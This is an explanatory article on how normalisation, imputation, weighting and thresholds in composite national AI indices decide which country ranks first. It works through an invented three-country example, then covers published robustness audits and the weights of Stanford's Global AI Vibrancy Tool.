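# How weighting choices in composite AI indices shape conclusions about which country leads

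## How a ranking of national AI strength is computed

A composite AI index gives each country a single score that combines many statistics about artificial intelligence, such as papers, patents, private investment, supercomputers, laws and job postings. Universities, consultancies, newspapers, international bodies and a Chinese state institute all publish such indices. Most publishers rank the countries by score, and readers use the ranking to judge how far the United States leads China or which country comes third.

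Each statistic that enters the score is called an indicator. Indicators on one theme, such as research or infrastructure, usually form a pillar, which gets its own score before the total is calculated. Turning the raw statistics into a ranking involves many decisions, few of which have a single right answer. The most visible of these is the choice of weights, which set how much each indicator counts.

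The standard guide to these decisions is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre helped to write. It has ten steps, some of which cover checking and presenting the result. The steps that determine the order of countries are defining what the index measures, choosing indicators, filling in missing data, putting everything on a common scale, setting weights, aggregating and ranking. An invented example with three countries and two indicators can illustrate all of them.

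| Country | AI investment (billion dollars) | AI patents (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 60 |
| C | 1 | 5 |

Country A invests five times as much in AI as country B, B has three times as many AI patents as A, and country C trails on both measures. Whether A or B "leads in AI" depends on the rest of the calculation.

### Defining the target and choosing indicators

The OECD warns that "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". AI strength has no agreed definition, and changing the definition can move a country further in a ranking than any change of weights. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) is designed to measure "vibrancy", the level of AI activity, development and impact within a country, and it ranked the United States first by a wide margin. *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (Fierce Network, 2026), an opinion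 piece, instead ranked countries on who is building the strongest "AI economy", with AI at work in factories, ports and hospitals. It placed China first, South Korea second and the United States tenth.

The definition should also specify whether the index counts inputs or outputs. Research spending is an input to innovation and new products are an output, so the OECD holds that an index of innovation performance should count only the products, or products per unit of spending. In the example, investment is an input and patents are roughly an output. Following the OECD's advice would remove investment from the index, and B would win easily. AI indices commonly include both. There is a case for this, since current spending may be a better guide to a country's position in five years than the patents it already holds, but the combined score then measures neither effort nor results alone.

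Data availability further limits which indicators an index can include. Fattorini and colleagues looked for indicators that were relevant, significant, accurate, traceable and available for many countries and years. They considered including the share of businesses that use AI, but the surveys cover too few countries, so their index has no direct measure of how many firms use the technology.

### Filling in missing data

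Even the indicators kept in an index have missing figures. An index builder can drop the country with the missing figure or estimate the figure, which statisticians call imputation. Fattorini and colleagues replace each missing figure with that year's median across countries. When no country has data on an indicator for a year, they leave the indicator out and spread its weight over the others.

The harm done by estimating a missing figure depends on why it is missing. If the reason is unrelated to the figure's value, an estimate from other countries or other indicators may be fair. If a state hides its computing capacity because it is unusually large or small, the estimate will be systematically wrong, and the OECD points out that no statistical test can detect this. A single estimate also looks as reliable as a real observation once it is in the table. Multiple imputation, which supplies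 several plausible values for each missing figure, at least shows the uncertainty.

Suppose C publishes no patent count. The median of A's 20,000 and B's 60,000 is 40,000, so C is assigned 40,000 patents, eight times its true number. This overstates C's strength. It also affects A and B, but the effect appears only when the counts are converted to the common scale.

### Putting dollars and patents on one scale

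Dollars and patents do not add up, so the builder has to convert them first. This is normalisation. The commonest method in AI indices is probably min-max scaling, which gives the lowest country 0, the highest 100 and the rest their proportional place between:

score = 100 × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

B's investment becomes 100 × (20 − 1) / (100 − 1) = 19.2, and A's patents become 100 × (20 − 5) / (60 − 5) = 27.3. A z-score measures instead how far a country stands from the average, in units of the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread):

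z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

When a few countries dwarf the rest, builders often take logarithms before scaling. Equal ratios then count as equal distances, so that a rise from 1 to 10 billion dollars is worth as much as a rise from 10 to 100 billion:

score = 100 × (log x − log lowest) / (log highest − log lowest)

With equal weights on the two indicators, the example comes out as follows.

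| Method | A | B | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 63.6 | 59.6 | 0 | A |
| z-scores | 0.52 | 0.45 | −0.96 | A |
| Logarithms, then min-max | 77.9 | 82.5 | 0 | B |
| Min-max, with the median in place of C's patents | 50.0 | 59.6 | 25.0 | B |

C never comes near first place, but its figures affect which country ranks first. In the bottom row, a guess replaces C's true figure of 5,000 patents, which had set the low end of the scale. A is now the lowest country on patents, so its patent score drops from 27.3 to 0 and it loses the lead.

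Something similar happens with the logarithms. A's fivefold lead in investment covers 35% of a scale that spans a factor of 100 (from C's 1 to A's 100), while B's threefold lead in patents covers 44% of a scale that spans only a factor of 12. If C had held 1,000 patents instead of 5,000, the patent scale would have been longer and A would have led again, by 86.6 to 82.5. If C is left out, plain min-max scaling gives A and B 50 each, because each is top on one indicator and bottom on the other.

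The top of the scale matters just as much. If A doubled its investment to 200 billion dollars, its score would stay at 100, but B's total would fall from 59.6 to 54.8 although nothing in B had changed. The OECD warns about outliers for this reason. Comparing min-max scores from different years also requires caution, at least where the builder resets the scale each time.

Dubey and Chakraborty, at India's National Institute of Public Finance and Policy, take logarithms of patents and venture capital in a small three-part index of AI diffusion because both are heavily skewed. The United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which the OECD uses as its running example, takes logarithms of telephones and electricity because these matter most at the early stages of development. That reasoning fits telephones better than it fits the most advanced AI, where the builder of a very large computing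 cluster needs the actual money and a logarithm shrinks the funding gap. Logarithms seem reasonable for measuring how widely countries share in the technology, but probably not for measuring who can pay for the largest projects.

### Weights as rates of exchange

The builder now multiplies each score by its weight and adds up. If the weights *w* sum to 1 and the scores are *s*, the weighted arithmetic mean is:

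total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Indices with pillars apply weights twice, first to the indicators within each pillar and then to the pillars themselves. An indicator's nominal weight, its stated share of the total, is therefore its share of the pillar multiplied by the pillar's share of the total. An indicator that makes up a quarter of a pillar worth 20% of the total has a nominal weight of 5%. Its influence, meaning how much it actually moves the final scores, can differ considerably from that weight. If nearly all countries score alike on an indicator, it does little to separate them, whatever its weight.

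In a weighted average, a weight sets a rate of exchange between indicators, though it is easily read as a statement of importance. With equal weights, one point on investment offsets one point on patents. One investment point is 0.99 billion dollars and one patent point is 550 patents, so one patent counts as much as 1.8 million dollars of investment. No one chose that figure, which follows from the gap between the top and bottom countries on each indicator. If A doubled its investment, the figure would rise to about 3.6 million dollars, even with the weights still at 50-50.

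Compensation is the name for what this exchange allows: strength on one indicator makes up for weakness on another, at the same rate however lopsided the country becomes. B is 80.8 points behind A on investment and 72.7 points ahead on patents. If *w* is the weight of investment, the two countries draw level when

80.8w = 72.7(1 − w)

which gives *w* = 47.4%. Below that B leads, above it A does. After logarithms the gaps are 34.9 and 44.2 points and the break-even weight rises to 55.9%. So for any investment weight between about 47% and 56%, a range that includes the innocent-looking 50%, the choice of scale picks the winner.

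Many people would object that patents cannot really stand in for missing money or missing chips. The geometric mean goes some way to meet them. It multiplies where the arithmetic mean adds:

total = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

With a geometric mean, a low score reduces the total more, and improving it raises the total more. For B, with 19.2 on investment and 100 on patents, an extra point on investment is worth about 5.2 points on patents. With equal weights and plain min-max scores, A leads by 52.2 to 43.8, twice its margin under the arithmetic mean, because B's lower score is below A's. A single zero makes the whole score zero, so a builder who uses this formula has to start the scale a little above zero.

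Even here, weights are still rates of exchange, though the rates vary. For weights that express only importance, the OECD points to non-compensatory methods, which compare countries by their order on each indicator and ignore the margins. A and B then tie under equal weights, with one win each, and the slightest extra weight on either indicator breaks the tie. The drawback is that a fivefold lead counts for no more than a lead of one per cent.

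Changing the weights cannot move C out of last place, because C scores lowest on both indicators. When one country scores at least as high as another on every indicator, it dominates the other, and no choice of weights can reverse their order. A and B both dominate C, but neither dominates the other, so the weights can decide which of them ranks higher. The more indicators an index has, the harder it is for one country to dominate another.

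The last step sorts the countries by score, which discards the size of the gaps between them. Under plain min-max scaling, the countries ranked 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 63.6, 59.6 and 0. A careful publisher will also run a sensitivity analysis, which recomputes the ranking under other defensible choices, and report each country's rank interval, the range of positions it takes. Across the variations so far, A and B each have a rank interval of 1 to 2, and C is always third.

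### Where the weights come from

One common way to set weights is to ask experts to divide a fixed number of points among the indicators, giving more to those that seem to matter more. The OECD thinks this works best with at most ten or twelve indicators, because the task becomes too taxing with more. For the Stanford tool, four senior members of the AI Index team set weights separately for eight pillars and the 42 indicators inside them, and Fattorini and colleagues took the median for each. Users can change the weights with sliders.

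When only four experts set the weights, one of them can shift the median enough to change which country leads. Suppose each expert splits ten points between investment and patents, and they give investment 3, 4, 5 and 6. The median is 4.5, so investment gets 45% of the weight and country B leads. If the expert who gave 4 had given 5, the median would be 5, investment would get 50%, and country A would lead.

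The OECD observes that most composite indices use equal weights, and that these can disguise the lack of any empirical basis for the choice. Equal weights at each level of an index can also give individual indicators unequal weights in the total. Puerta Pereira, in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, describes how the 2024 Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, uses simple averages to combine indicators into dimensions, dimensions into pillars, and pillars into a total. One of the four dimensions in its government pillar held a single indicator, whether the country has a national AI strategy. Another held five, including cybersecurity. With three pillars in all, the strategy had a nominal weight of one twelfth, five times cybersecurity's one sixtieth.

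Giving each indicator equal weight has the opposite weakness, because it counts near-duplicates twice. If the example included a second patent series, such as patent applications, in the same proportions as the first, investment's weight would fall from half to a third. B would then lead by 73.1 to 51.5, although the added series gives no new information about either country. Two highly correlated indicators may still measure different things, however, and the OECD advises against reducing weights because of correlation alone.

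Statistical methods derive the weights from the data. The best known, principal component analysis, finds the combination of indicators that captures as much as possible of the variation between countries, and gives large weights to indicators that move together. These weights reflect patterns in the data rather than what matters for AI. The method also needs correlated indicators, and in the example the correlation between investment and patents is about −0.07, too weak to produce sensible weights. Fattorini and colleagues mention the method and note that it makes the result harder to interpret. Dubey and Chakraborty kept equal weights and used it only as a check, which left their ranking almost unchanged. Another technique, "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights that maximize its score. Under it, A would be scored entirely on investment and B entirely on patents, and both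 would score 100.

Finally, index builders give indicators less weight when the data are patchy. The Stanford experts thought education and responsible AI relatively important, but Fattorini and colleagues report that both pillars received lower weights because some countries had much better coverage than others. This is defensible because errors in the data distort a ranking more when they carry a large weight, but the OECD sees a bias towards whatever is easiest to count. Readers also cannot tell from a low weight whether the builders thought the subject minor or the data poor.

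### Totals or per head

The example has so far used national totals. If A has 300 million people, B has one billion and C has five million, each total can instead be divided by population before scaling.

| Country | Investment per person (dollars) | Patents per million people | Min-max score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 333 | 67 | 50.4 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| C | 200 | 1,000 | 78.7 |

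Per head, C goes from last to first. B, which could lead on totals with a small shift of weights, is now last on both indicators, so it ranks last under any weights. This means that A and C both dominate B, whereas on totals A and B dominated C. Only the order of A and C still depends on the weights, with A ahead if investment counts for more than 70%. Dominance therefore holds whatever the weights, but only for a given set of indicators in a given form, such as totals or per-head figures.

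The OECD considers it necessary to scale by population, income or some other measure of size to compare small and large countries objectively. Scaling is right for comparing how intensively countries work on AI or how well they use what they have, but not for comparing their ability to train the largest models, because a small country with a high rate per person may still lack the chips. The Stanford tool lets users switch between total and scaled figures. The Global AI Index, started by the British news company Tortoise Media and now published by The Observer newspaper, combines both in one score. Security Informed (2024), a trade news site, described the index's indicators as a mixture of "scale" (total capacity) and "intensity" (capacity relative to population and economy). Mixing the two has odd effects. With investment as a total and patents per head, A scores 50.4, C 50.0 and B 9.6,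 and it is hard to say what these scores measure.

### The main indices

Publishers change their indices so often that counts of indicators and countries go out of date within a year or two. When Puerta Pereira surveyed the field, the Global AI Index had 122 indicators and covered 83 countries. According to Taiwan News, a later edition under The Observer had 108 indicators and covered 93 countries. Oxford Insights has rebuilt its readiness index around six pillars instead of three. At Stanford, Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues announced a "streamlined indicator set" in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (2025). In the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI promised another update by the end of 2026.

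The Chinese index in the table comes from the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC). 刘 (2026) reported its dimensions in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. Two unrelated products share the name Global AI Index, one from The Observer and one from WITSA (2026), an alliance of technology industry associations. Some indices concern rules and rights more than strength, such as the one behind the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), which adds up answers to 12 questions and sorts countries into tiers. Sources also count indicators differently, with Puerta Pereira counting 28 in the International Monetary Fund's index and Fattorini and colleagues counting 29.

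| Index (edition) | Publisher | Stated object of measurement | Indicators | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool (2025) | Stanford HAI | Activity, development and impact of AI | 42 in the 2024 edition, since streamlined | 36 |
| Global AI Index (latest) | The Observer | AI capability, through implementation, innovation and investment | 108 | 93 |
| Global AI Innovation Index (2026) | ISTIC with Peking University | AI innovation and development | 41 | 46 |
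| Global AI Index (2026) | WITSA | Development of AI ecosystems | 83 | 105 |
| Government AI Readiness Index (2025) | Oxford Insights | Readiness of governments for AI | 69 | 195 |
| AI Preparedness Index (2023) | International Monetary Fund | Preparedness of economies for AI | 28 or 29 | 174 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI (2024) | Global Center on AI Governance | Progress towards responsible AI | 19 | 138 |
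| AI and Democratic Values Index (2025) | Center for AI and Digital Policy | Alignment of AI policies with democratic values | 12 | 80 |

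## What robustness audits of country indices have found

In the invented example with countries A, B and C, taking logarithms or moving a few points of weight changed which country led. Real indices combine dozens of indicators for a hundred countries or more, and nobody can tell whether their rankings are equally fragile just by looking at the formula. A robustness audit tests this by recomputing the ranking under many combinations of defensible choices.

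Two recent audits, of the Global Innovation Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI, are detailed enough to follow step by step. The first index ranks countries on innovation in general, and the second ranks them on how well they govern AI. Neither measures AI strength, but like the rankings that do, both use min-max scaling, pillars and weighted averages.

### How auditors trace a change in rank to its cause

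Both audits draw on two techniques that Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005) proposed for composite indices in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*. Uncertainty analysis measures how much the results vary when the choices made in building an index vary, and sensitivity analysis measures how much of that variation each choice causes. All three researchers, from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), also worked on the OECD handbook, whose 2005 version is by Nardo, Saisana and colleagues.

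In the uncertainty analysis, a computer typically draws a set of choices at random, ranks the countries, and repeats this thousands of times. Each country gets a rank interval, often the middle 90% of its simulated ranks.

The sensitivity analysis compares variances. The auditor fixes one choice at one option, averages the result over all the other choices, and does the same for every other option. The share of the variation that this choice causes on its own is

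S = variance of those averages / total variance

The A and B example is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the auditor considers two scales and two weights for investment. A's lead over B, in points, is as follows.

| | Investment weight 45% | Investment weight 55% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain min-max | −3.6 | 11.7 | 4.0 |
| Logarithms, then min-max | −8.6 | −0.7 | −4.6 |
| Average | −6.1 | 5.5 | −0.3 |

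The four leads have a variance of about 56. The average leads at the two weights have a variance of 34, so the weight causes about 60% of the variation. The average leads on the two scales have a variance of 19, so the scale causes about a third. The remaining 6% comes from the interaction between weight and scale, because changing the weight by ten points moves the lead by 15.4 points on the plain scale but only 7.9 on the logarithmic scale.

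These shares depend on the range of options the auditor thinks plausible. If the weight could vary only between 49% and 51%, the scale would cause more than 90% of the variation. An audit that finds weights hardly matter may therefore have varied them only a little.

### The audit of the Global Innovation Index

The business scholar Soumitra Dutta introduced the Global Innovation Index in 2007, and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, joined the project in 2011. WIPO later partnered with Dutta's own institute, but that partnership has ended, according to the Portulans Institute's *Statement on the Global Innovation Index* (2026). The 2025 edition covers 139 economies with 78 indicators in seven pillars. Five pillars, including institutions and infrastructure, measure inputs to innovation, and the other two measure outputs. Inputs and outputs each make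 up half of the final score.

In *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025) ran 5,000 simulations, varying three things at once.

| Choice | Published index | Alternatives in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar weights within each half | 20% for each input pillar, 50% for each output pillar | Random weights of 10–30% and 40–60% |
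| Missing data | No estimates; the remaining indicators are averaged | Estimates from a statistical model, or from the ten most similar economies |
| Averaging of the pillars | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean and forms between the two |

The published method leaves out indicators for which a country has no data. This is effectively an estimate, because it gives the same result as assigning the country its own average on the other indicators in the group. A country can therefore raise its score by withholding a figure that is below that average, and the JRC team acknowledge that the rule might encourage this.

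The published ranking held up well. Every published rank fell inside its 90% interval, and for 85 of the 139 economies the interval was less than ten places wide. For 73% of them the published rank was fewer than three places from the median simulated rank. Seven economies had intervals wider than 20 places.

| Economy | Published rank | Width of 90% interval (places) |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | 62 | 21 |
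| Seychelles | 75 | 29 |
| Botswana | 87 | 24 |
| Brunei Darussalam | 88 | 33 |
| Ghana | 101 | 21 |
| Madagascar | 120 | 26 |
| Malawi | 125 | 23 |

(The audit's own conclusion instead names five economies, Qatar and Iran among them. These do not match its results and may be left over from an earlier edition.)

Missing data seems to be the main reason for the widest intervals. Lagüera González and colleagues report that most of the economies sensitive to how gaps are treated lack a fairly large share of their figures. In editions up to 2016, more than 40 economies had intervals wider than 20 places. The index team then began requiring figures for at least 66% of the input indicators and 66% of the output indicators, and the JRC team credit this rule with the improvement that followed. The rule probably stabilized the ranking more than any refinement of the weights could have.

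The narrow intervals apply only under certain conditions. The simulated weights stayed fairly close to the published ones, and inputs and outputs always counted for half the score each. The auditors kept the choice of indicators, the treatment of outliers and the min-max scaling fixed, and they treated the data as free of error. The auditors are also not complete outsiders. They work at the index team's invitation, and the JRC helped design the index's current approach to weights in 2012 and recommended the criteria for including countries.

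*Assessing the robustness of composite indicators* (2023), a study from outside this circle, found a much less stable ranking. It re-ranked the 129 countries of the 2019 edition with weights derived from the data, using principal component analysis to weight the indicators within each of the 21 groups and the "benefit of the doubt" method to weight the groups themselves. Countries moved by 10.9 places on average, with the largest shifts in the middle of the ranking. India and Macedonia each moved by more than 40 places. Switzerland stayed first, but Singapore dropped ten places.

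The two results are compatible because they concern different sets of alternatives. The JRC team also tried "benefit of the doubt" weights, but required each pillar to supply between 5% and 20% of a country's score. Under those limits, the new scores correlated with the published ones at 0.995, and only Switzerland reached the maximum. In the 2023 study, 31 countries reached it, and a second calculation was needed to separate them. A method that gives the most weight to each country's strengths favors countries that are strong in only a few areas, so the average move of 10.9 places is a poor measure of error in the index. It does suggest that the JRC's intervals hold only for readers who broadly accept the index's design.

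### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The 2026 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI covers 135 countries. AI policy makes up 60% of the score, civil society engagement 10%, and "enabling conditions" such as the rule of law and cybersecurity 30%. A final penalty cuts the score by up to 10% if a government uses AI systems that the index classes as an unacceptable risk. In *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) report a statistical "pre-audit" of the index, done with an adapted JRC tool.

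The pre-audit compared 47 rankings. Forty-two came from combining seven ways of normalising the data with three sets of weights (the index's own, equal and random) and two kinds of average. The other five used only the order of countries, not the size of the gaps between them.

Switching between linear normalisations, such as min-max scaling and z-scores, made little difference as long as the average was arithmetic. Random weights had a larger effect. Equal weights had a larger effect still, because they raise civil society engagement from a tenth of the score to a third, while the random weights stayed closer to the published ones. Methods based on order moved countries further. The largest changes came from the geometric mean and from the Copeland rule, which compares countries two at a time and credits each with the weights of the pillars on which it scores higher.

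The geometric mean matters so much here because many countries have very uneven profiles. Suppose one country scores 50 on all three pillars, and another scores 70 on AI policy, 0 on civil society and 35 on enabling conditions. With the index's weights, the uneven country leads by 52.5 to 50 under an arithmetic mean but trails by 49.1 to 50 under a geometric mean. The 49.1 already reflects a softened penalty, because the pre-audit adds 50 to each pillar score before multiplying and subtracts 50 from the result, so that a single zero does not wipe out the total. Zeros are common in this index because many countries have no policy on some of the subjects in its survey.

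Adeleke and colleagues base their published rank intervals on only the 15 rankings that combine linear normalisation with an arithmetic mean, leaving out those that use a geometric mean. They also drop each country's best and worst result. Some of the intervals are still wide.

| Country | Published rank | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6–11 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
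| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| Ukraine | 44 | 26–49 |
| India | 46 | 37–55 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |

China's published rank lies near the top of its interval and South Africa's near the bottom, so the published method favours China and disadvantages South Africa. Because normalisation made little difference, China's low positions most likely come from equal weighting, which gives civil society a larger share. The order of the United States and China varies less than their individual ranks. Each interval omits one result at each end, and the two countries' intervals do not overlap, so the United States must be ahead in at least 13 of the 15 rankings.

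Adeleke and colleagues justify the restriction by saying that these 15 rankings respect the structure of the index. They also argue that letting strengths offset weaknesses suits a field in which most countries have only begun to make policy. That is a reasonable case for using the arithmetic mean in the main ranking, but a weaker one for leaving the geometric mean out of the intervals, which are supposed to show how much the choice of method matters. Someone who thinks that a strong AI policy cannot make up for an absent civil society has reason to consider the published intervals too narrow.

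### Why nominal weight and influence diverge

Audits vary the weights on the assumption that weights control how much each indicator influences the final score. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) showed that weights often control this influence only loosely. The paper measures an indicator's influence by its "main effect", the same ratio of variances as before, now taken across countries. This is the share of the variation in final scores that would disappear, on average, if the indicator could be held fixed.

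In the preprint's example, a university dean rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, giving each a third of the weight. Suppose the three scores are uncorrelated, but publication scores have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1. Publications then account for 78% of the variation in the totals and the others for 11% each, so the ratings are in effect a ranking by publications. (The preprint prints 1.6% for the others, but its formula gives 11%.)

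The dean can repair this by standardising the scores, which gives all three the same variance. But if teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, the main effect of publications is then 23% and that of each of the others is 66%. These figures add up to more than 100% because correlated indicators share some variation. Teaching has nearly three times the influence of research even though the weights are still equal.

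Min-max scaling does not solve the first problem, because it gives the indicators' scores the same range but not the same variance. If one country is far ahead on an indicator, the other countries all score near zero, and the indicator does little more than separate the leader from the rest.

Paruolo and colleagues found large gaps of this kind in well-known rankings. These are their figures for the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking.

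| Indicator | Nominal weight | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Review by academics | 40% | 0.82 |
| Review by recruiters | 10% | 0.54 |
| Teacher–student ratio | 20% | 0.20 |
| Citations per faculty member | 20% | 0.41 |
| International staff | 5% | 0.12 |
| International students | 5% | 0.17 |

The recruiters' opinion has half the weight of the teacher–student ratio and well over twice its main effect.

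One remedy is to calculate the weights that would give each indicator its intended influence. Paruolo and colleagues derive a formula for this, assuming a straight-line relation between each indicator and the total. The formula has a single solution, which in most of the indices they studied included negative weights, so a country would lose points for doing better on some indicators. No publisher would accept that, so the stated importance could not be achieved with those data. An AI index whose experts want research to count twice as much as infrastructure may face the same problem if the two rise and fall together.

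An indicator can have a large main effect merely because it moves with the others, even if deleting it would hardly change the ranking. Adeleke and colleagues tested influence more directly by leaving out one indicator at a time and counting the changes in rank. By this test, their ranking of responsible AI depended most on the share of low-carbon energy, which has a nominal weight of 3% at most. Removing it caused a combined shift of 34 positions. Its correlation with the rule of law, another of the enabling conditions, is only 0.14. An indicator that is weakly correlated with the others is likely to have a modest main effect, but leaving it out removes information that the rest of the index does not supply.

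The Global Innovation Index no longer uses weights to express importance. Since 2012 its builders have given each indicator a weight of 1 or 0.5, chosen so that indicators account for similar amounts of variation within their groups. Lagüera González and colleagues call the usual reading of weights as importance "traditional, yet erroneous". Two of the 78 indicators, net inflows of foreign direct investment and growth in labour productivity, still account for less than 9% of the variation in their groups.

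### Hidden weights in the thresholds

Many index builders fix the minimum and maximum of a min-max scale in advance instead of taking them from the lowest- and highest-scoring countries. This keeps scores comparable from year to year, and the maximum can also serve as a policy target. Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues (2024) showed in *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators* that these thresholds also act as weights.

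One of their cases, the European Commission's Digital Economy and Society Index, ranked the 27 EU members on 33 indicators, including the percentage of firms that use AI. The Commission had set the ceiling for this indicator at 75%, with its targets for the coming years in mind. In the 2022 data, Denmark had the highest figure, 24%, so it scored only 32 out of 100 on this indicator, and the differences between countries' scores were small.

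Kelemen and colleagues lowered the ceiling for the share of firms using AI to 39%, still well above Denmark's share, and changed nothing else. Denmark overtook Finland for first place, and further down, France swapped places with Germany and Hungary with Slovakia. Each percentage point of firms using AI had been worth 1.33 points and was now worth 2.56. This changed the gaps between countries as much as multiplying the indicator's weight by 1.9 would have, although its nominal weight stayed the same.

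Both ceilings are reasonable. A 75% ceiling measures how far a country is from a distant goal, while a 39% ceiling measures how it compares with its neighbours today. But thresholds also affect the weighting, so a committee that sets the weights first and leaves the thresholds to its statisticians may not notice that it has let them decide part of the weighting.

The same team tested the Environmental Performance Index, which covers 180 countries. One of its 40 indicators, on the state of natural habitats, had a scale from 0 to 1, although actual values ran only from 0.252 to 0.786. Rescaling the indicator to fit the data moved some countries by four places in the overall ranking. In another test, the team used a search algorithm to look for the thresholds that would change the digital ranking most. Belgium fell from 16th to 21st, and Cyprus, France and Italy each rose three places. A worst-case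 search is little guide to how likely such changes are, but it gives an idea of how much an index's builder could favour a particular country without changing the weights.

Kelemen and colleagues list 15 more indices that use such thresholds, including the Global Innovation Index and Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index. The JRC audit of the Global Innovation Index did not vary the scaling. The pre-audit of the responsible AI index did, and found a small effect. This is consistent with the Danish case, where most countries also kept their positions, because a change that is minor for the ranking as a whole can still decide which country comes first.

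### Which pairs of countries keep their order

Rank intervals are a poor guide to which of two countries is ahead. If one country's interval is 3 to 8 and the other's is 5 to 10, the first may still be ahead in every simulation, because the same choices can move both up or down together. To judge whether, for example, the United States leads China, it is better to test the pair directly.

Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, developed a test for weighted averages that needs no simulation. It starts from dominance, which no change of weights can overturn. Rescaling a component cannot overturn dominance either, as long as the countries stay in the same order on that component. This is why taking logarithms could not lift C above A or B in the invented example.

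Most interesting pairs fall short of dominance, and for these Foster and colleagues measure how much change in the weights the order can withstand:

r = L / (L + D)

Here L is the leader's margin under the published weights, and D is the largest margin by which the leader trails on any single component. The result, which runs from 0 to 1, is the largest fraction of the total weight that a critic can take proportionally from all components and reassign freely without reversing the order.

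With equal weights and plain min-max scaling, A leads B by 4.0 points overall but trails by 72.7 on patents, so r is about 5%. Moving that fraction of investment's weight to patents lowers investment's share from 50% to about 47.4%, the break-even weight calculated earlier, at which A and B tie.

Foster and colleagues applied the measure to 2004 data from the Human Development Index, which then gave equal weight to health, education and living standards.

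| Pair | Margin (L) | Largest deficit (D) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia ahead of Sweden | 0.006 | 0 | 100% |
| Iceland ahead of the United States | 0.012 | 0.031 | 27.9% |
| Ireland ahead of Canada | 0.006 | 0.037 | 14.3% |

Australia leads Sweden by the same margin as Ireland leads Canada, but Australia is ahead on all three components, while Ireland is well behind on health. Iceland's margin is twice as large as Australia's but less secure. The gap between two final scores is therefore not enough to judge how secure a lead is.

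Of all pairs of the 177 countries, 69.7% were fully robust, meaning that no choice of weights could reverse their order. Among the top ten countries, only 4 of the 45 pairs were fully robust. Japan's lead over the United States had a robustness score (r) of just 0.7%, so even a small change in the weights could have reversed it. Countries near the top have similar totals but different strengths, whereas a rich country usually scores higher than a very poor one on every component. An index can therefore be robust for most pairs without reliably showing which of two leading countries is ahead.

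AI indices are likely to have fewer fully robust country pairs than the Human Development Index, because they can have seven or eight pillars, while the HDI has three components that tend to rise together.

### Whether the index measures the right thing

All these tests take the indicators as given, apart from leaving one out at a time. They can show that a ranking follows firmly from its indicators, but not whether those indicators represent innovation, responsible AI or AI strength. Lagüera González and colleagues acknowledge this, calling statistical soundness "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for a sound index.

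The 2025 innovation index added a "youth demographic dividend" indicator, which gives credit to countries with young populations and so mainly benefits African ones. It correlates with the overall index at −0.76, and the JRC team recommend keeping it as background information outside the core of the index. This makes sense statistically, since an indicator that is negatively correlated with the others makes the ranking more sensitive to weights. But the team accept that the indicator has conceptual value, and a young population may be an advantage for future innovation, so one can't decide from correlations whether it belongs in the index.

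Following such advice too readily is also risky. Builders who keep only the indicators that agree with each other will get narrow rank intervals, even if all those indicators miss the same part of what the index is meant to measure. An index of AI strength based on papers, patents and conference attendance could easily pass an audit while ignoring computing power.

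## Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool

The Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which dates from 2017, is part of the AI Index, a project of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) that also publishes an annual report. Early versions let users change each indicator's weight, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes one with three preset weightings. The 2024 edition is the easiest to examine because Fattorini and colleagues published all its default weights, along with tables showing how complete their data were.

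The tool's developers did not publish rank intervals. Their paper mentions "thorough robustness checks", but the methodology describes none, and it lists a feature for testing other ways of filling gaps in the data only as an idea for later versions. Much of the testing needs no simulation, though, because the published weights and scores are enough to calculate how far the weights would have to change for China to overtake the United States.

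### What each indicator counts

The 2024 edition scores 36 countries. It puts each indicator on a plain min-max scale, averages the indicators within each of eight pillars, and then averages the pillars. The four experts on the AI Index team each assigned points from 0 to 10, and the medians are the default weights. The pillar weights total 35 points.

| Pillar | Points | Share of total | Reason given for holding the weight down |
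|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10 | 28.6% | None |
| Economy | 8 | 22.9% | Too little on the adoption of AI |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 17.1% | Nothing on data centres |
| Policy and governance | 4 | 11.4% | Nothing on government AI budgets |
| Education | 2 | 5.7% | Bias towards English |
| Responsible AI | 2 | 5.7% | Possible overlap with research |
| Public opinion | 2 | 5.7% | Less relevant than other pillars |
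| Diversity | 1 | 2.9% | Few indicators, low coverage |

Public opinion is the only category whose weight Fattorini and colleagues justify purely by its importance. They call infrastructure critical but give it three-fifths the weight of research because they lacked figures on things like data centres. Readers who think computing power will decide which country leads therefore can't treat infrastructure's 17% weight as the team's estimate of how much it matters.

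Multiplying the weights at the two levels gives each indicator's nominal weight. Patents, for example, have 8 of the 70 points in research and development, which has 10 of the 35 pillar points:

8/70 × 10/35 = 3.3%

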